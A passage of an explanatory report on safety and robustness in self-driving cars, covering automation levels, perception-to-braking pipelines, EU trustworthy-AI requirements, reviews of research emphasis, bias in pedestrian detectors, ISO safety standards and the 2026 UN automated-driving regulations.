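# Robustness and Safety in Self-Driving Vehicles: Requirements, Methods and Evidence

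## What do robustness and safety mean for a self-driving car?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which sensors and software do the driving, within stated limits, without constant human supervision. Engineers call this hardware and software an automated driving system (ADS). An ADS must be safe, meaning that it exposes nobody inside or outside the vehicle to an unreasonable risk of harm. It must also be robust, meaning that it keeps performing adequately when its inputs or surroundings are disturbed, unfamiliar or manipulated, for instance when low sun dazzles a camera. European policy combines safety and robustness in a single requirement, but a system can have either without the other.

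### Levels of automation

The most widely accepted vocabulary for driving automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the standards body SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. The taxonomy's six levels depend on who performs the "dynamic driving task" and who performs the fallback. The dynamic driving task includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination or departure time. The fallback is the response when equipment fails or the car reaches the edge of its design conditions.

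| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
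| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Driver assistance usually means Levels 1 and 2. A Level 2 car may steer, brake and accelerate for an hour, but the driver has to supervise the whole time and remains responsible. An ADS begins at Level 3, where the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but has to respond when the system issues a request to intervene, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert. At Level 4 nobody needs to respond, so the system has to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state such as standing on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on.

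The levels apply to features, not whole vehicles, so one car can have a Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 traffic-jam feature. They also reflect the roles that the person and the feature are meant to have. Someone who fails to watch the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, and an observer cannot determine a feature's level just by watching the car. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment. The levels describe how driving tasks are divided between the person and the system and do not set a standard for how well those tasks are performed, so a Level 4 shuttle could well be more dangerous than a Level 2 car with an attentive driver.

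In *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Fernández Llorca and Gómez (2021) call the levels a solid basis but point to several gaps. One is that it is unclear what should happen when a Level 3 user ignores a request to intervene. SAE International describes an automatic stop in the lane after a prolonged lack of response, but its document imposes no requirements. Fernández Llorca and Gómez also doubt that Level 3 users can safely do other things, because they must react to relevant failures in good time and so, in practice, have to stay attentive almost constantly.

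Level 5 is hard to separate from Level 4 because every real system has some limits, and the difference between the two levels is how wide those limits are. The limits are called the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions for which the developer designed the system. SAE International's examples include a feature that works only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings, and a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Any statement about a system's safety holds only for a particular ODD, and even the level can change with conditions. Fernández Llorca and Gómez describe an automatic parking system that reaches Level 4 by day and only Level 3 at night.

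### From sensor to brake

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h along a street of parked vehicles when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The system has to get from raw sensor data to braking in stages, which it repeats many times a second.

The car first senses the street. Cameras record it in colour, radar measures the distance and speed of objects, and lidar times reflected laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. The van blocks the view of the cameras and the lidar, so the pedestrian first appears as a few pixels and points at the van's edge.

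The system also has to know where the car is. Fernández Llorca and Gómez explain that satellite positioning gives a rough location, which narrows the search to one area of a detailed digital map. Software then matches current sensor data to the map to find the car's heading and its position, ideally to within a few centimetres. The map shows the lanes, the street layout and the nearest crossing.

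Perception software turns the sensor data into a list of objects. Typically, a neural network trained on many labelled images marks a region as "pedestrian" and attaches a confidence score. That score may be low when only a shoulder and one leg are visible. Other software links successive detections into a track, which gives the pedestrian's position and speed.

Prediction software extends the track into the future by estimating how likely the pedestrian is to stop at the edge of the van, keep walking or step back. Fernández Llorca and Gómez list information relevant to this estimate: the person's age, position and speed, the weather and street layout, and whether the person is in a group or has noticed the car. In 2021, they considered this modelling to be at an early stage of research.

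The planner then selects a path and a speed, which must follow traffic rules, stay within the car's physical limits, and leave enough room for the pedestrian's likely movements. The car might brake hard in its lane, or brake and move left if the oncoming lane is empty. Finally, control software converts the plan into brake pressure and steering angle, then measures and corrects any deviation from the planned path.

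In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) judge AI predominant in localisation, perception, prediction and planning, and somewhat less important in control. The AI components, whose behaviour is hardest to specify in advance, therefore tend to come early in the chain, and the later stages depend on their output. Even a perfect brake controller will not protect a pedestrian whom the perception software has merged with the van. Some developers remove the boundaries between stages by training one end-to-end model that turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands.

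### How robustness and safety come apart

Reliability and security are distinct from safety and robustness. Reliability is the ability to perform a function consistently without failing. It does not guarantee safety, since a detector can consistently miss every pedestrian under an umbrella. Security is protection against deliberate interference.

A car can stay safe even when one of its components makes a mistake. Suppose the perception software in the van scene produces ten sets of detections a second and misses the pedestrian in two consecutive sets. If the planner responded to each set in isolation, the car would release its brakes and then slam them on again. A sensible design makes the planner robust to this brief error by keeping the pedestrian's track for a short while and assuming that the pedestrian is still walking. A person at walking pace moves less than 30 centimetres in a fifth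 of a second, so any error in the assumed position is small, and the car keeps slowing down.

This tolerance has a limit. SAE International describes a Level 3 highway feature whose operational design domain (ODD) requires visible lane lines. If the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature keeps driving by relying on other sensors, its digital map or the vehicle ahead. If they disappear for longer, it prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over.

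The opposite case is a system with excellent components and a bad driving policy, meaning the rules, written or learned, by which it chooses speed and spacing. Suppose the pedestrian comes into view 12 metres ahead, and half a second passes before the brakes take hold. The stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. With firm braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and it hits the pedestrian at roughly 40 km/h. From 30 km/h it needs about 9 metres and stops in time. Perception may be flawless in both cases. The danger comes from the choice to pass a row of parked vans at a speed that leaves no room for what they might hide, and no improvement in the detector would remove it.

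### The European requirement and its four parts

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI set out seven non-binding requirements for AI in its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). One is "technical robustness and safety"; the others cover matters such as privacy, transparency and accountability. The group divided this requirement into four parts. PANELFIT, a set of guidelines that connects the requirement to EU data-protection law, lists them as resilience to attack and security; general safety and a fallback plan for when something goes wrong; accuracy; and reliability and reproducibility. Fernández Llorca and Gómez worked out what each part would mean for self-driving cars. They follow the group's 2020 checklist, which puts the fallback plan under reliability instead.

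**Security and resilience to attack.** An attacker outside the car can blind or deceive its sensors, send it false data by radio, or alter road signs so that a neural network misreads them. An attacker with access to the car's internal network could take full control of the vehicle. Fernández Llorca and Gómez consider complete protection impossible because some attacks will always succeed, so they emphasize resilience. They define a resilient system as one that adjusts before, during or after a disturbance, expected or not, to keep performing its required operations. Redundant sensors and fault-tolerant computers serve this purpose as much as encryption does.

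**Fallback and general safety.** A self-driving car's fallback plan is usually a way to reach a minimal risk condition. If a Level 4 vehicle in a city centre suffers a relevant failure, it might switch on its hazard lights, pull over, park and summon help. "Minimal" risk is harder to define, because a stop that is sensible on a quiet street could be deadly in a tunnel. Fernández Llorca and Gómez conclude that nobody can set an absolute minimum outside a closely defined scenario, and in 2021 they found very little research on fallback strategies or how to test them. General safety also includes the comparison with human drivers. Safety is defined in terms of "unreasonable" risk, and since no driving is free of risk, people can disagree about how much is unreasonable.

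**Accuracy.** Measuring a self-driving car's accuracy takes more than one number. For the whole vehicle, analysts count crashes, failures or human interventions per kilometre. Each stage of the driving system also has its own measures, such as the error in the car's estimated position or the distance between a pedestrian's predicted and actual path. For a pedestrian detector, recall is the share of real pedestrians that it detects, TP/(TP + FN), and precision is the share of its detections that are real, TP/(TP + FP). Here TP is the number of true positives, FN the number of missed pedestrians and FP the number of false alarms. Raising recall often lowers precision, and vice versa.

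Engineers must choose a threshold, the confidence score at which the system treats a detection as real. A high threshold produces few false alarms but misses a considerable share of pedestrians. A low threshold catches nearly all of them, but the car then brakes for things that are not there, which annoys its users and can cause rear-end collisions. Better detectors reduce this trade-off but do not eliminate it. Fernández Llorca and Gómez argue that choosing the threshold is a policy decision as well as a technical one, because it involves weighing one group's injuries against another's. That seems right, although manufacturers usually make the choice within their own engineering departments.

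**Reliability and reproducibility.** A test result is more useful if another laboratory can reproduce it. This is fairly easy in simulators and on closed tracks, but hard on open roads. However, a system can produce reproducible results without being robust. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a manufacturer could tune a system to the standard dummies used on a test track while it still fails to react to pedestrians with different clothing and appearance.

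Reproducibility also affects whether a car should learn while it drives. Fernández Llorca and Gómez oppose this because a model that changes in use may no longer be the model that passed its tests. They accept retraining away from the road, for example to teach a detector to recognise pedestrians in face masks. The Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a short policy brief, adds that a substantial change to an AI component may require new tests if it could alter the vehicle's behaviour.

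### Faults, insufficient ability and attack

If the car in the van scene hits the pedestrian, the collision could have quite different causes. One is a malfunction, such as a failed radar unit, a computer that loses power or a brake caliper that sticks. SAE International calls this a "system failure". The usual defence is to detect the fault and switch to a spare. In one of SAE's Level 4 examples, a computing module fails and the system uses a redundant module to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition.

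Every part may also have worked as its designers intended, but the car was not good enough. Perhaps the training images contained few half-hidden pedestrians, or the specification never required the car to slow down beside parked vans. Engineers call protection against such hazards safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which has its own ISO standard. SAE International does not count a passing lapse by a Level 1 or 2 feature as a system failure if it stems from the feature's inherent design limits. The supervising driver is expected to compensate for it. From Level 3 upwards, nobody is supervising, so the system has to handle its own limitations or recognise them in time to hand over control or stop.

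The remaining possibility is an attack, in which a person causes the failure on purpose. Attackers can break a component or exploit an existing weakness. For example, a sticker can make a neural network misread a stop sign without damaging anything in the car, because the network was not good enough at reading signs to begin with.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one cause may not address another. A second, identical computer protects the pedestrian if the first one loses power. But if both run the same detector on the same images, a half-hidden pedestrian or a sticker that causes an error in one will cause the same error in the other.

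## Why does safety dominate research on self-driving transport?

The evidence that safety dominates research on self-driving vehicles is weaker than reviews of trustworthy AI suggest. These reviews often report that researchers give safety more attention than privacy, fairness or any other requirement, especially where machines move among people. Safety does come first in a broad review of AI in industry and in vehicle developers' public reports. In a 2026 review of transport, however, more studies of vehicle control fell under sustainability than under robustness. Even where safety comes first, it usually does not make up a majority.

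### Testing the claim

In *When Industry meets Trustworthy AI*, Vyhmeister and Castañé (2024) counted how often each of the seven EU requirements came up in papers published between 2012 and June 2022. Robustness and safety had the largest share, at 27.37%, and fairness the smallest, at 3.95%. Vyhmeister and Castañé searched three databases and Google Scholar, then screened papers by title and, in doubtful cases, by abstract. Each paper had to deal with at least one of the requirements and with either an industrial use of AI or a technology such as robotics or cloud computing.

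The paper's own count table gives slightly different results. The last column below shows the shares calculated from the table's 482 mentions of the requirements.

| Requirement | What it covers in a self-driving car | Published share | Mentions | Share of 482 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | Attacks, failures, accuracy, reliability | 27.37% | 126 | 26.1% |
| Transparency | Records and explanations of what the car did | 22.63% | 104 | 21.6% |
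| Privacy and data governance | Data about passengers and passers-by | 19.3% | 108 | 22.4% |
| Human agency and oversight | People's ability to understand and overrule the car | 16.3% | 75 | 15.6% |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Jobs, energy use, traffic | 5.56% | 28 | 5.8% |
| Accountability | Audits, and compensation after a crash | 4.9% | 23 | 4.8% |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Equal safety and equal access | 3.95% | 18 | 3.7% |

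Privacy and transparency swap places, but the top and bottom of the ranking stay the same. These are shares of mentions, and one paper can mention several requirements. The same table also sorts the literature by type of research, with 308 entries. If each paper has only one type, there are 308 papers, and about 41% of them dealt with robustness and safety.

A bigger problem is that the percentages describe industry as a whole, and Vyhmeister and Castañé give no figure for transport. They write that the transport industry is increasingly interested in transparency but focuses mainly on robustness, safety and collaboration between people and machines. The three papers they cite on safety concern robots that work beside people, an attack on a robot's learned behaviour, and the detection of suspicious movement in crowds. None is about cars. The statement may well be true, but it is the reviewers'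 impression rather than a measurement.

In *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021) searched for papers that combined a term such as "driverless" with "ethics" or "moral". They kept 238 articles, of which 195 were theoretical. More than half mentioned the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom to save in an unavoidable accident.

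They also examined 86 documents from 29 companies with permits to test self-driving vehicles in California. They read these against a list of 21 ethical issues and checked the results with a keyword-counting program. More companies addressed safety and cybersecurity than any other issue, followed by sustainability and the common good, then human oversight. No company addressed fairness. Companies write these documents for investors, customers and regulators, so the ranking shows how they want to appear, which may differ from how their engineers spend their time.

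Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics*, found a different order when they sorted ten years of transport studies by five properties: robustness, explainability, fairness, privacy and sustainability. For vehicle control, their summary table lists nine studies under sustainability, five under robustness, four each under explainability and privacy, and none under fairness. Two further entries combine robustness with methods for managing machine-learning systems in use. Only five studies across transport and logistics dealt with fairness, and they concerned deliveries and emergency services. These numbers are small, but they do not support the idea that safety displaces all other research topics.

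### The trolley problem

In the version of the trolley problem that the philosopher Philippa Foot made famous in 1967, a runaway trolley will kill five track workers unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. A self-driving car might face a similar choice, but its developers would have to decide in advance what it should do. Some researchers propose that the car should minimise total harm, others that it should follow moral duties or the public's preferences.

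According to studies that Martinho and colleagues review, people approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and would like others to buy them, but would rather ride in a car that protects its passengers at all costs. The Moral Machine experiment, a large online survey, found a strong preference for sparing children, but Germany's ethics code for automated driving prohibits distinctions based on personal features in unavoidable accidents.

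Critics consider trolley cases unrealistic for self-driving cars. The outcomes in a trolley case are certain, but a real car has to act on probabilities. The scenario also requires the car to have enough control to choose a victim but not enough to avoid the collision. Finally, it assumes that the car makes an explicit decision, which not every design does.

Defenders reply that self-driving cars will not eliminate crashes, and that weaker versions of the dilemma could occur. In one example, a bus swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge, and the car can either brake and hit the bus or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. Some philosophers add that even artificial cases can help people work out principles for designers.

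The defenders are right that a car distributes risk among people, but it does so mainly in ordinary driving. A car that moves closer to a cyclist to leave more room for an oncoming lorry shifts some risk onto the cyclist, even if nobody is hurt. The company reports address this problem more directly than much of the philosophy does. None describes a trolley case, although Nuro, which makes delivery vehicles without passengers, notes that its vehicles could put people's safety above their cargo. Other companies discuss slowing down where a parked car might hide a child, the same choice of speed as in the example of the parked vans.

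### How search terms and categories change the ranking

Martinho and colleagues count the trolley problem as a matter of safety and cybersecurity, which is why they can conclude that academics, like companies, put safety first. One could just as reasonably count it under fairness, since the dispute is about whose life the car should protect. That change might move fairness to the top of the academic ranking.

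Their search terms also affect which papers they find. "Ethics" and "moral" find papers by philosophers but miss an engineering paper on backup brakes unless it uses one of those words. Vyhmeister and Castañé's queries include "robotics" and "logistics" but no word for cars, driving or transport. In one database they accepted any paper with the word "safety" if it matched the other terms. In another they required the full phrase "Technical Robustness and Safety", which few engineers would write, but accepted "fairness" or "transparency" alone.

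Cinà and colleagues have no category called safety. Their nine sustainability studies describe ways to shrink neural networks so that they need less computing power. Another reviewer might call this efficiency and exclude the studies, which would make robustness the largest category, with five of the remaining 13.

A review's choice of subject can also predetermine its answer. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, surveyed methods for explaining what a driving system does and concluded that they are essential for meeting the other requirements. They criticised an earlier survey for covering only camera-based end-to-end models and so leaving out explanation methods for systems with separate perception and planning stages.

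None of these reviews classifies all research on self-driving vehicles by requirement, so the true share for safety is unknown. The bottom of the ranking varies less between reviews than the top. Fairness came last in the industry-wide count, and neither the company reports nor the vehicle-control studies covered it.

### Why safety attracts attention

The most obvious explanation is that cars can kill people. The Joint Research Centre notes that self-driving vehicles operate in public spaces, where they may endanger strangers who never consented to the risk. The industry-wide review offers some support for this explanation. Robustness and safety accounted for 36.8% of mentions in robotics, where machines can physically injure people, against about 27% overall. Lack of consent explains less, because it is also a privacy problem, as passers-by have not agreed to let the car film them either.

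Safety is also easier to define and measure than other requirements, because researchers can count outcomes such as crashes and missed pedestrians. Cinà and colleagues cite a review of more than 20 definitions and measures of fairness, and note that many researchers think explainability lacks a formal framework. But measuring safety can be difficult too. In 2022 the Joint Research Centre was still calling for ways to compare self-driving cars with human drivers without endless testing.

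Safety probably dominates partly because of tradition. Carmakers had safety engineers, crash tests and standards long before they used neural networks, so researchers studying a new hazard have much more to build on than those studying fairness. Approval rules, which have traditionally centred on safety, also encourage safety research. The reviews do not test either explanation, but Cinà and colleagues attribute much of the interest in privacy to EU law, including the General Data Protection Regulation, which suggests that legal duties do influence what researchers study.

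Companies also have a commercial motive. Martinho and colleagues argue that self-driving cars will sell only if people trust them, and Kuznietsov and colleagues cite a survey in which 68% of US drivers were wary of self-driving vehicles. Ford and Intel both published reports with "A Matter of Trust" in the title. The commercial motive explains these company reports better than it explains academic papers, because most academic authors don't sell cars.

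Finally, safety problems suit technical solutions. Martinho and colleagues suggest that companies favour issues they can answer with engineering, and even the privacy sections of Mercedes-Benz's reports emphasise practical design measures. Similarly, academic studies of sustainability in vehicle control examine smaller networks rather than whether driverless taxis would increase traffic. This cannot be the whole explanation, because unequal detection of pedestrians is also a technical problem that engineers can measure with ordinary tools, yet it has received little attention.

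### What the emphasis leaves out

Several of the other six requirements, such as human agency and oversight, also affect safety. The Joint Research Centre warns that people outside a self-driving car may take advantage of it if they know it will always stop. Companies also differ on whether the vehicle or a remote operator should have the final say. In the reports that Martinho and colleagues read, Mercedes-Benz and Intel appear to leave the decision to the vehicle, while AutoX lets the operator overrule it.

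Privacy can conflict with safety. It is unrealistic to ask every passer-by for permission to film, so the Joint Research Centre recommends processing the images in real time or removing identifying details. But blurring a pedestrian's face may also hide where the pedestrian is looking, which a prediction model may need as input. Anonymisation therefore has to keep the features that matter for driving. Transparency is also difficult in practice, because a continuous record of everything the car senses and decides takes a great deal of storage and bandwidth.

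Accountability determines what happens to people after a crash. An injured person would need costly expert help to show that a car's software was at fault, so the Joint Research Centre says shifting the burden of proof to the manufacturer would be friendlier to victims. Liability may also distort how manufacturers design cars. Martinho and colleagues describe a manufacturer that could program a car to swerve and kill fewer people. A court might treat the swerve as deliberate targeting and award punitive damages, so the manufacturer might pay less if the car continued and killed more. The researchers think this example oversimplifies the law, but they consider the tension between ethics and liability real.

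Societal and environmental well-being covers effects that even perfectly safe vehicles could have. The Joint Research Centre expects driverless vehicles to reduce driving work and new jobs to offset only part of the loss. It considers the wider effects on society and the environment very uncertain.

### Unequal detection of pedestrians

Fairness has the closest connection to safety. For the Joint Research Centre, fairness includes keeping all road users equally safe. By that standard, a car that is safe on average is still unfair if it is more likely to injure some road users than others.

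*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reported that leading algorithms performed clearly worse on children, and warned that this could lead to unequal crash outcomes. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues ran a much larger test, which they have since revised, of eight neural-network detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two people labelled the pedestrians' apparent age and gender, and one dataset already had labels for skin tone. The researchers used only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. They then calculated the miss rate, the share of pedestrians that a detector fails to find (1 minus recall).

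| Group | Average miss rate, all images | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.75% | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Children | 43.89% | 41.25% | 63.20% |
| Men | 20.32% | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Women | 21.52% | 17.32% | 36.57% |
| Lighter skin | 30.15% | 27.31% | 47.17% |
| Darker skin | 29.71% | 27.16% | 44.01% |

The gap between the shares of children and adults that detectors missed is 20.14 percentage points, and every detector, including the better ones, missed a larger share of children. Cascade R-CNN, one of the most accurate, missed 26.57% of children and 5.12% of adults, so a child was about five times as likely to go undetected.

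A developer who looked only at the overall miss rate would have little reason to suspect this problem, because children made up only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians with age labels. With the average miss rates above, including them raises the overall figure from 23.75% to about 24.3%.

Li and colleagues think that size is a likely cause, because children occupy fewer pixels and small objects are harder to detect. The height of an object in an image is roughly

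h = fH/D

where H is its real height, D its distance and f the camera's focal length in pixels. A child 1.1 metres tall therefore looks as tall as a 1.75-metre adult at only 63% of the distance. Suppose a detector first notices the adult at 30 metres. If apparent height is all that matters, it will notice the child at about 19 metres, which is less than the 21 metres the car in the earlier example needs to stop from 50 km/h.

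*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of eight detection methods, examines whether gaps in detection between groups persist among pedestrians of similar size in the image. If size is the whole cause, sharper cameras would help, but if children are also missing from the training data, developers need more pictures of them.

The results for gender and skin tone are less clear. Li and colleagues found no significant average difference between men and women by day, but at night the detectors missed women more often, by 3.37 percentage points. The average difference by skin tone was not significant, though three detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often, by 2.17 to 3.9 points. Kuznietsov and colleagues cite the study as evidence of a bias against people with darker skin, but its current version does not support that claim. The study also does not rule out such a bias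 in other systems, because its skin-tone data came from a single American dataset with 789 darker-skinned pedestrians.

These tests used research detectors on single camera images. A self-driving car may also have lidar and radar, and its sensors record a pedestrian many times in succession, so the miss rates do not translate directly into injury rates. Still, although tracking can make up for a brief miss, as in the van example, it cannot follow a child the detector has never found.

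### The case for putting safety first

Kuznietsov and colleagues argue that safety underpins the other requirements. It also strictly limits what a system may do, while the others tend to be broader criteria, so they suggest that safety could be treated as a separate set of requirements. This view has merit, because a car that cannot stop reliably should not be on the road even if it protects everyone's data, and explaining a fatal crash afterwards does not reverse the harm.

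The scale of road transport is another reason for research to focus on safety. The Joint Research Centre notes that even a small improvement over human drivers could save many lives, and that excessive expectations could delay this benefit. Crash records are needed to judge whether self-driving cars have achieved such an improvement.

This is a strong argument for requiring cars to be safe before they go on the road, but a weaker one for giving safety most of the research effort, because the value of another study depends on what researchers already know. It also does not establish whose safety should improve. A developer could reduce total injuries while children remained at greater risk than adults. The Joint Research Centre would allow a car to respond differently to different road users to correct such inequalities, for example by driving more slowly where children are likely to be.

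## What do safety standards and regulations require?

Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out how engineers can find and reduce hazards in self-driving cars. Companies generally follow these standards voluntarily, whereas laws and regulations determine which cars they may sell. The main standards are ISO 26262, which covers faults; ISO 21448, which covers cars that work as designed but not well enough to be safe; and ISO/PAS 8800, which applies both approaches to AI components. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems (ADSs). They require an ADS to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, but leave manufacturers considerable freedom in how they prove this.

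### Faults

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electronics or software. Engineers rate a hypothetical malfunction in a particular driving situation on three scales.

| Scale | What engineers estimate | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly people could be hurt | S1: light or moderate injuries | S3: death, or injuries that people may not survive |
| Exposure | How often the car is in that situation | E1: very rarely | E4: more than a tenth of operating time |
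| Controllability | Whether the driver or others can avoid the harm | C1: at least 99% of drivers can | C3: fewer than 90% of drivers can |

Each scale also has a class 0, for hazards that need no integrity level. Otherwise, the three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. The standard assigns the level with a lookup table, but adding the three digits gives the same result: a sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

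A fault in the brake controller could leave the driverless car on the street of parked vans unable to slow down. At 50 km/h it could kill a pedestrian, so the severity is S3. A city car spends much of its time on streets with pedestrians, so the exposure is E4. Nobody is at the wheel to pull the parking brake, so the controllability is C3. The digits add up to 10, so the protection against this fault must meet level D. If the same car had a driver, and 95% of drivers could avoid the collision by using the parking brake, the controllability would be C2 and the protection would only have to meet level C, which is less strict.

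Level D calls for the strictest development and testing methods and sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation. Engineers may divide a level D requirement between two components that each meet a lower level only if they can show that the two will not fail together.

### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448 (2022) covers safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a working detector missing a half-hidden pedestrian. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a Level 3 user falling asleep. The standard sorts the driving scenarios within a system's operational design domain (ODD) into four areas, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025). The examples below apply these areas to the van scene.

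| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses in plain view, and the car stops. | Area 2: low sun dazzles the camera, and engineers know that the detector then misses people. |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: nobody has considered a pedestrian in a carnival costume, but the car would stop. | Area 3: nobody has considered a pedestrian carrying a large mirror, and the car would not stop. |

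A scenario leaves Area 3 as soon as an engineer thinks of it and recognises the danger, so the mirror example does not strictly belong there.

Engineers can work on Area 2 directly, for example by improving the camera, adding a radar, lowering the car's speed or excluding low sun from the ODD, and then testing whether the remedy works. They have to search for Area 3 scenarios through road driving, simulation and analysis of what could confuse the system. Each discovery moves a scenario to Area 2, and a successful remedy moves it to Area 1. Nobody can count the scenarios that remain in Area 3, so the case for release depends partly on how rarely new hazards still turn up.

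Machine learning makes this search harder. Patel and colleagues note that learned models may react unpredictably to new events and inconsistently to similar inputs. A car that handles one half-hidden pedestrian may therefore miss another who looks similar to a human observer. This weakens the usual assumption that one successful test covers similar cases.

### AI components

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less consensus. ISO/PAS 8800 applies beyond driving automation. For instance, unlike ISO 21448, it covers an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

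The document contains few detailed requirements because ISO considers the uses of AI in vehicles too varied, and the technology too changeable, to specify exactly which processes or product features would make the remaining risk acceptable. Instead, developers write an assurance argument for each project that explains, with evidence, why the AI component is safe enough for its role in that vehicle. This argument becomes part of the safety case for the whole vehicle.

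Developers start with safety requirements from the vehicle's hazard analysis, which other standards cover, and turn them into requirements for the AI component. They choose a type of model and the software around it, prepare the data, then train and test the model. If a test reveals a weakness, they change the model, the data or the requirement. If the component meets its requirements for only some inputs, they must tell the engineers responsible for the wider system, who may add a sensor or narrow the ODD. After the car goes on sale, developers collect data from the road and periodically re-examine the assurance argument. If they retrain the model, they validate and approve it again.

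Datasets have their own lifecycle. Developers analyse how gaps in the data, such as too few examples of children in a training set, could cause a dangerous error. They then write data requirements to prevent or reduce those gaps, and link these requirements to the safety requirements for the AI component. They have to check the finished dataset against its requirements and maintain it as conditions change.

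### From a missed stop sign to a set of images

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) works through the example of a component that detects road signs in camera images. The hazard is that the car drives past a stop sign without stopping.

Vehicle engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They divide this by the number of stop signs the car is likely to meet in that distance to get the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. Hawkins gives no figures for this calculation, but if the limit were one miss and the car met 500 signs, it could miss no more than 0.2% of them. The engineers then consider the camera's frame rate, the car's top speed and its braking on a bad road. As a result, they require the component to detect a stop sign on the car's path,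 in the correct location, in 95% of frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.

A 95% detection rate per frame can satisfy a much stricter limit per sign because the car sees each sign many times. At 50 km/h, the car takes nearly six seconds to cover 80 metres, so a camera recording ten frames per second captures almost 60 frames. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of missing the sign in five consecutive frames would be 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. But the errors are not independent, because a branch that hides the sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. The engineers therefore need evidence about how often errors occur in consecutive frames, as well as the average error rate.

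Two further requirements state that false detections may occur in at most 1% of frames, apparently, and that the sign's estimated position may be off by at most 1.2 metres. At ten frames per second, a 1% rate would produce a false detection about every ten seconds, so the decision software has to wait for several detections before it brakes.

Model developers cannot train directly against "95% of frames within 80 metres", so Hawkins combines the three requirements in one metric, mean average precision. It summarises the precision a detector achieves at different levels of recall. A detection counts as correct only if the predicted box sufficiently overlaps the true one, measured as

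IoU = area of overlap / area of union

where IoU stands for "intersection over union". The model must score at least 0.90, and it must do so across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

The weakest step is the one from metres to this score. Hawkins asks developers to show that a box that fails the overlap test also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. A safety argument also needs the converse, that a box that passes the test is always within the limit. A single score can also be high despite an unacceptable miss rate if there are very few false alarms, so developers have to justify the 0.90 threshold against each of the three original requirements.

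The metric then leads to requirements for the data. The developers in the example have about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, taken on German roads, but the car will drive in the UK.

| Data requirement | How the developers meet it |
|---|---|
| Images must resemble those from the car's own camera. | They use images from a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution. |
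| All signs must be ones found on UK roads. | They remove images of signs that the UK does not use. |
| Each box must contain the whole sign, even if something partly hides it. | They train the people who draw the boxes and check random samples. |
| Every type of sign must have the same number of images. | They merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and use fewer of the many speed-limit signs. |
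| The images must cover every viable combination of conditions. | They add synthetic images, including rain, fog and glare. |

The last requirement is the most demanding. The ranges for weather, light, obstruction and damage give 1,728 combinations, although some are impossible. With 43 classes of sign, that makes 74,304 cases, which is more than the number of images. Real photographs could not cover them all, so the quality of the synthetic images becomes part of the safety argument.

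The developers start with a network from a self-driving truck and train many candidate models. They choose the one that meets the requirements and best balances missed signs against false alarms. People not involved in development prepare a separate set of test images, with extra examples of difficult combinations such as fog, poor light and a partly hidden sign. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. Hawkins wants it to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver, but does not convert the haze setting into metres of visibility or give a human score. If the model proved inadequate in thick fog, the vehicle engineers could bar the car from driving in it.

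### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a UN body, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, which contain the same technical rules. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law-firm blog that described the drafts in May, explains that they apply to Level 3 and above and that other regulations cover driver assistance.

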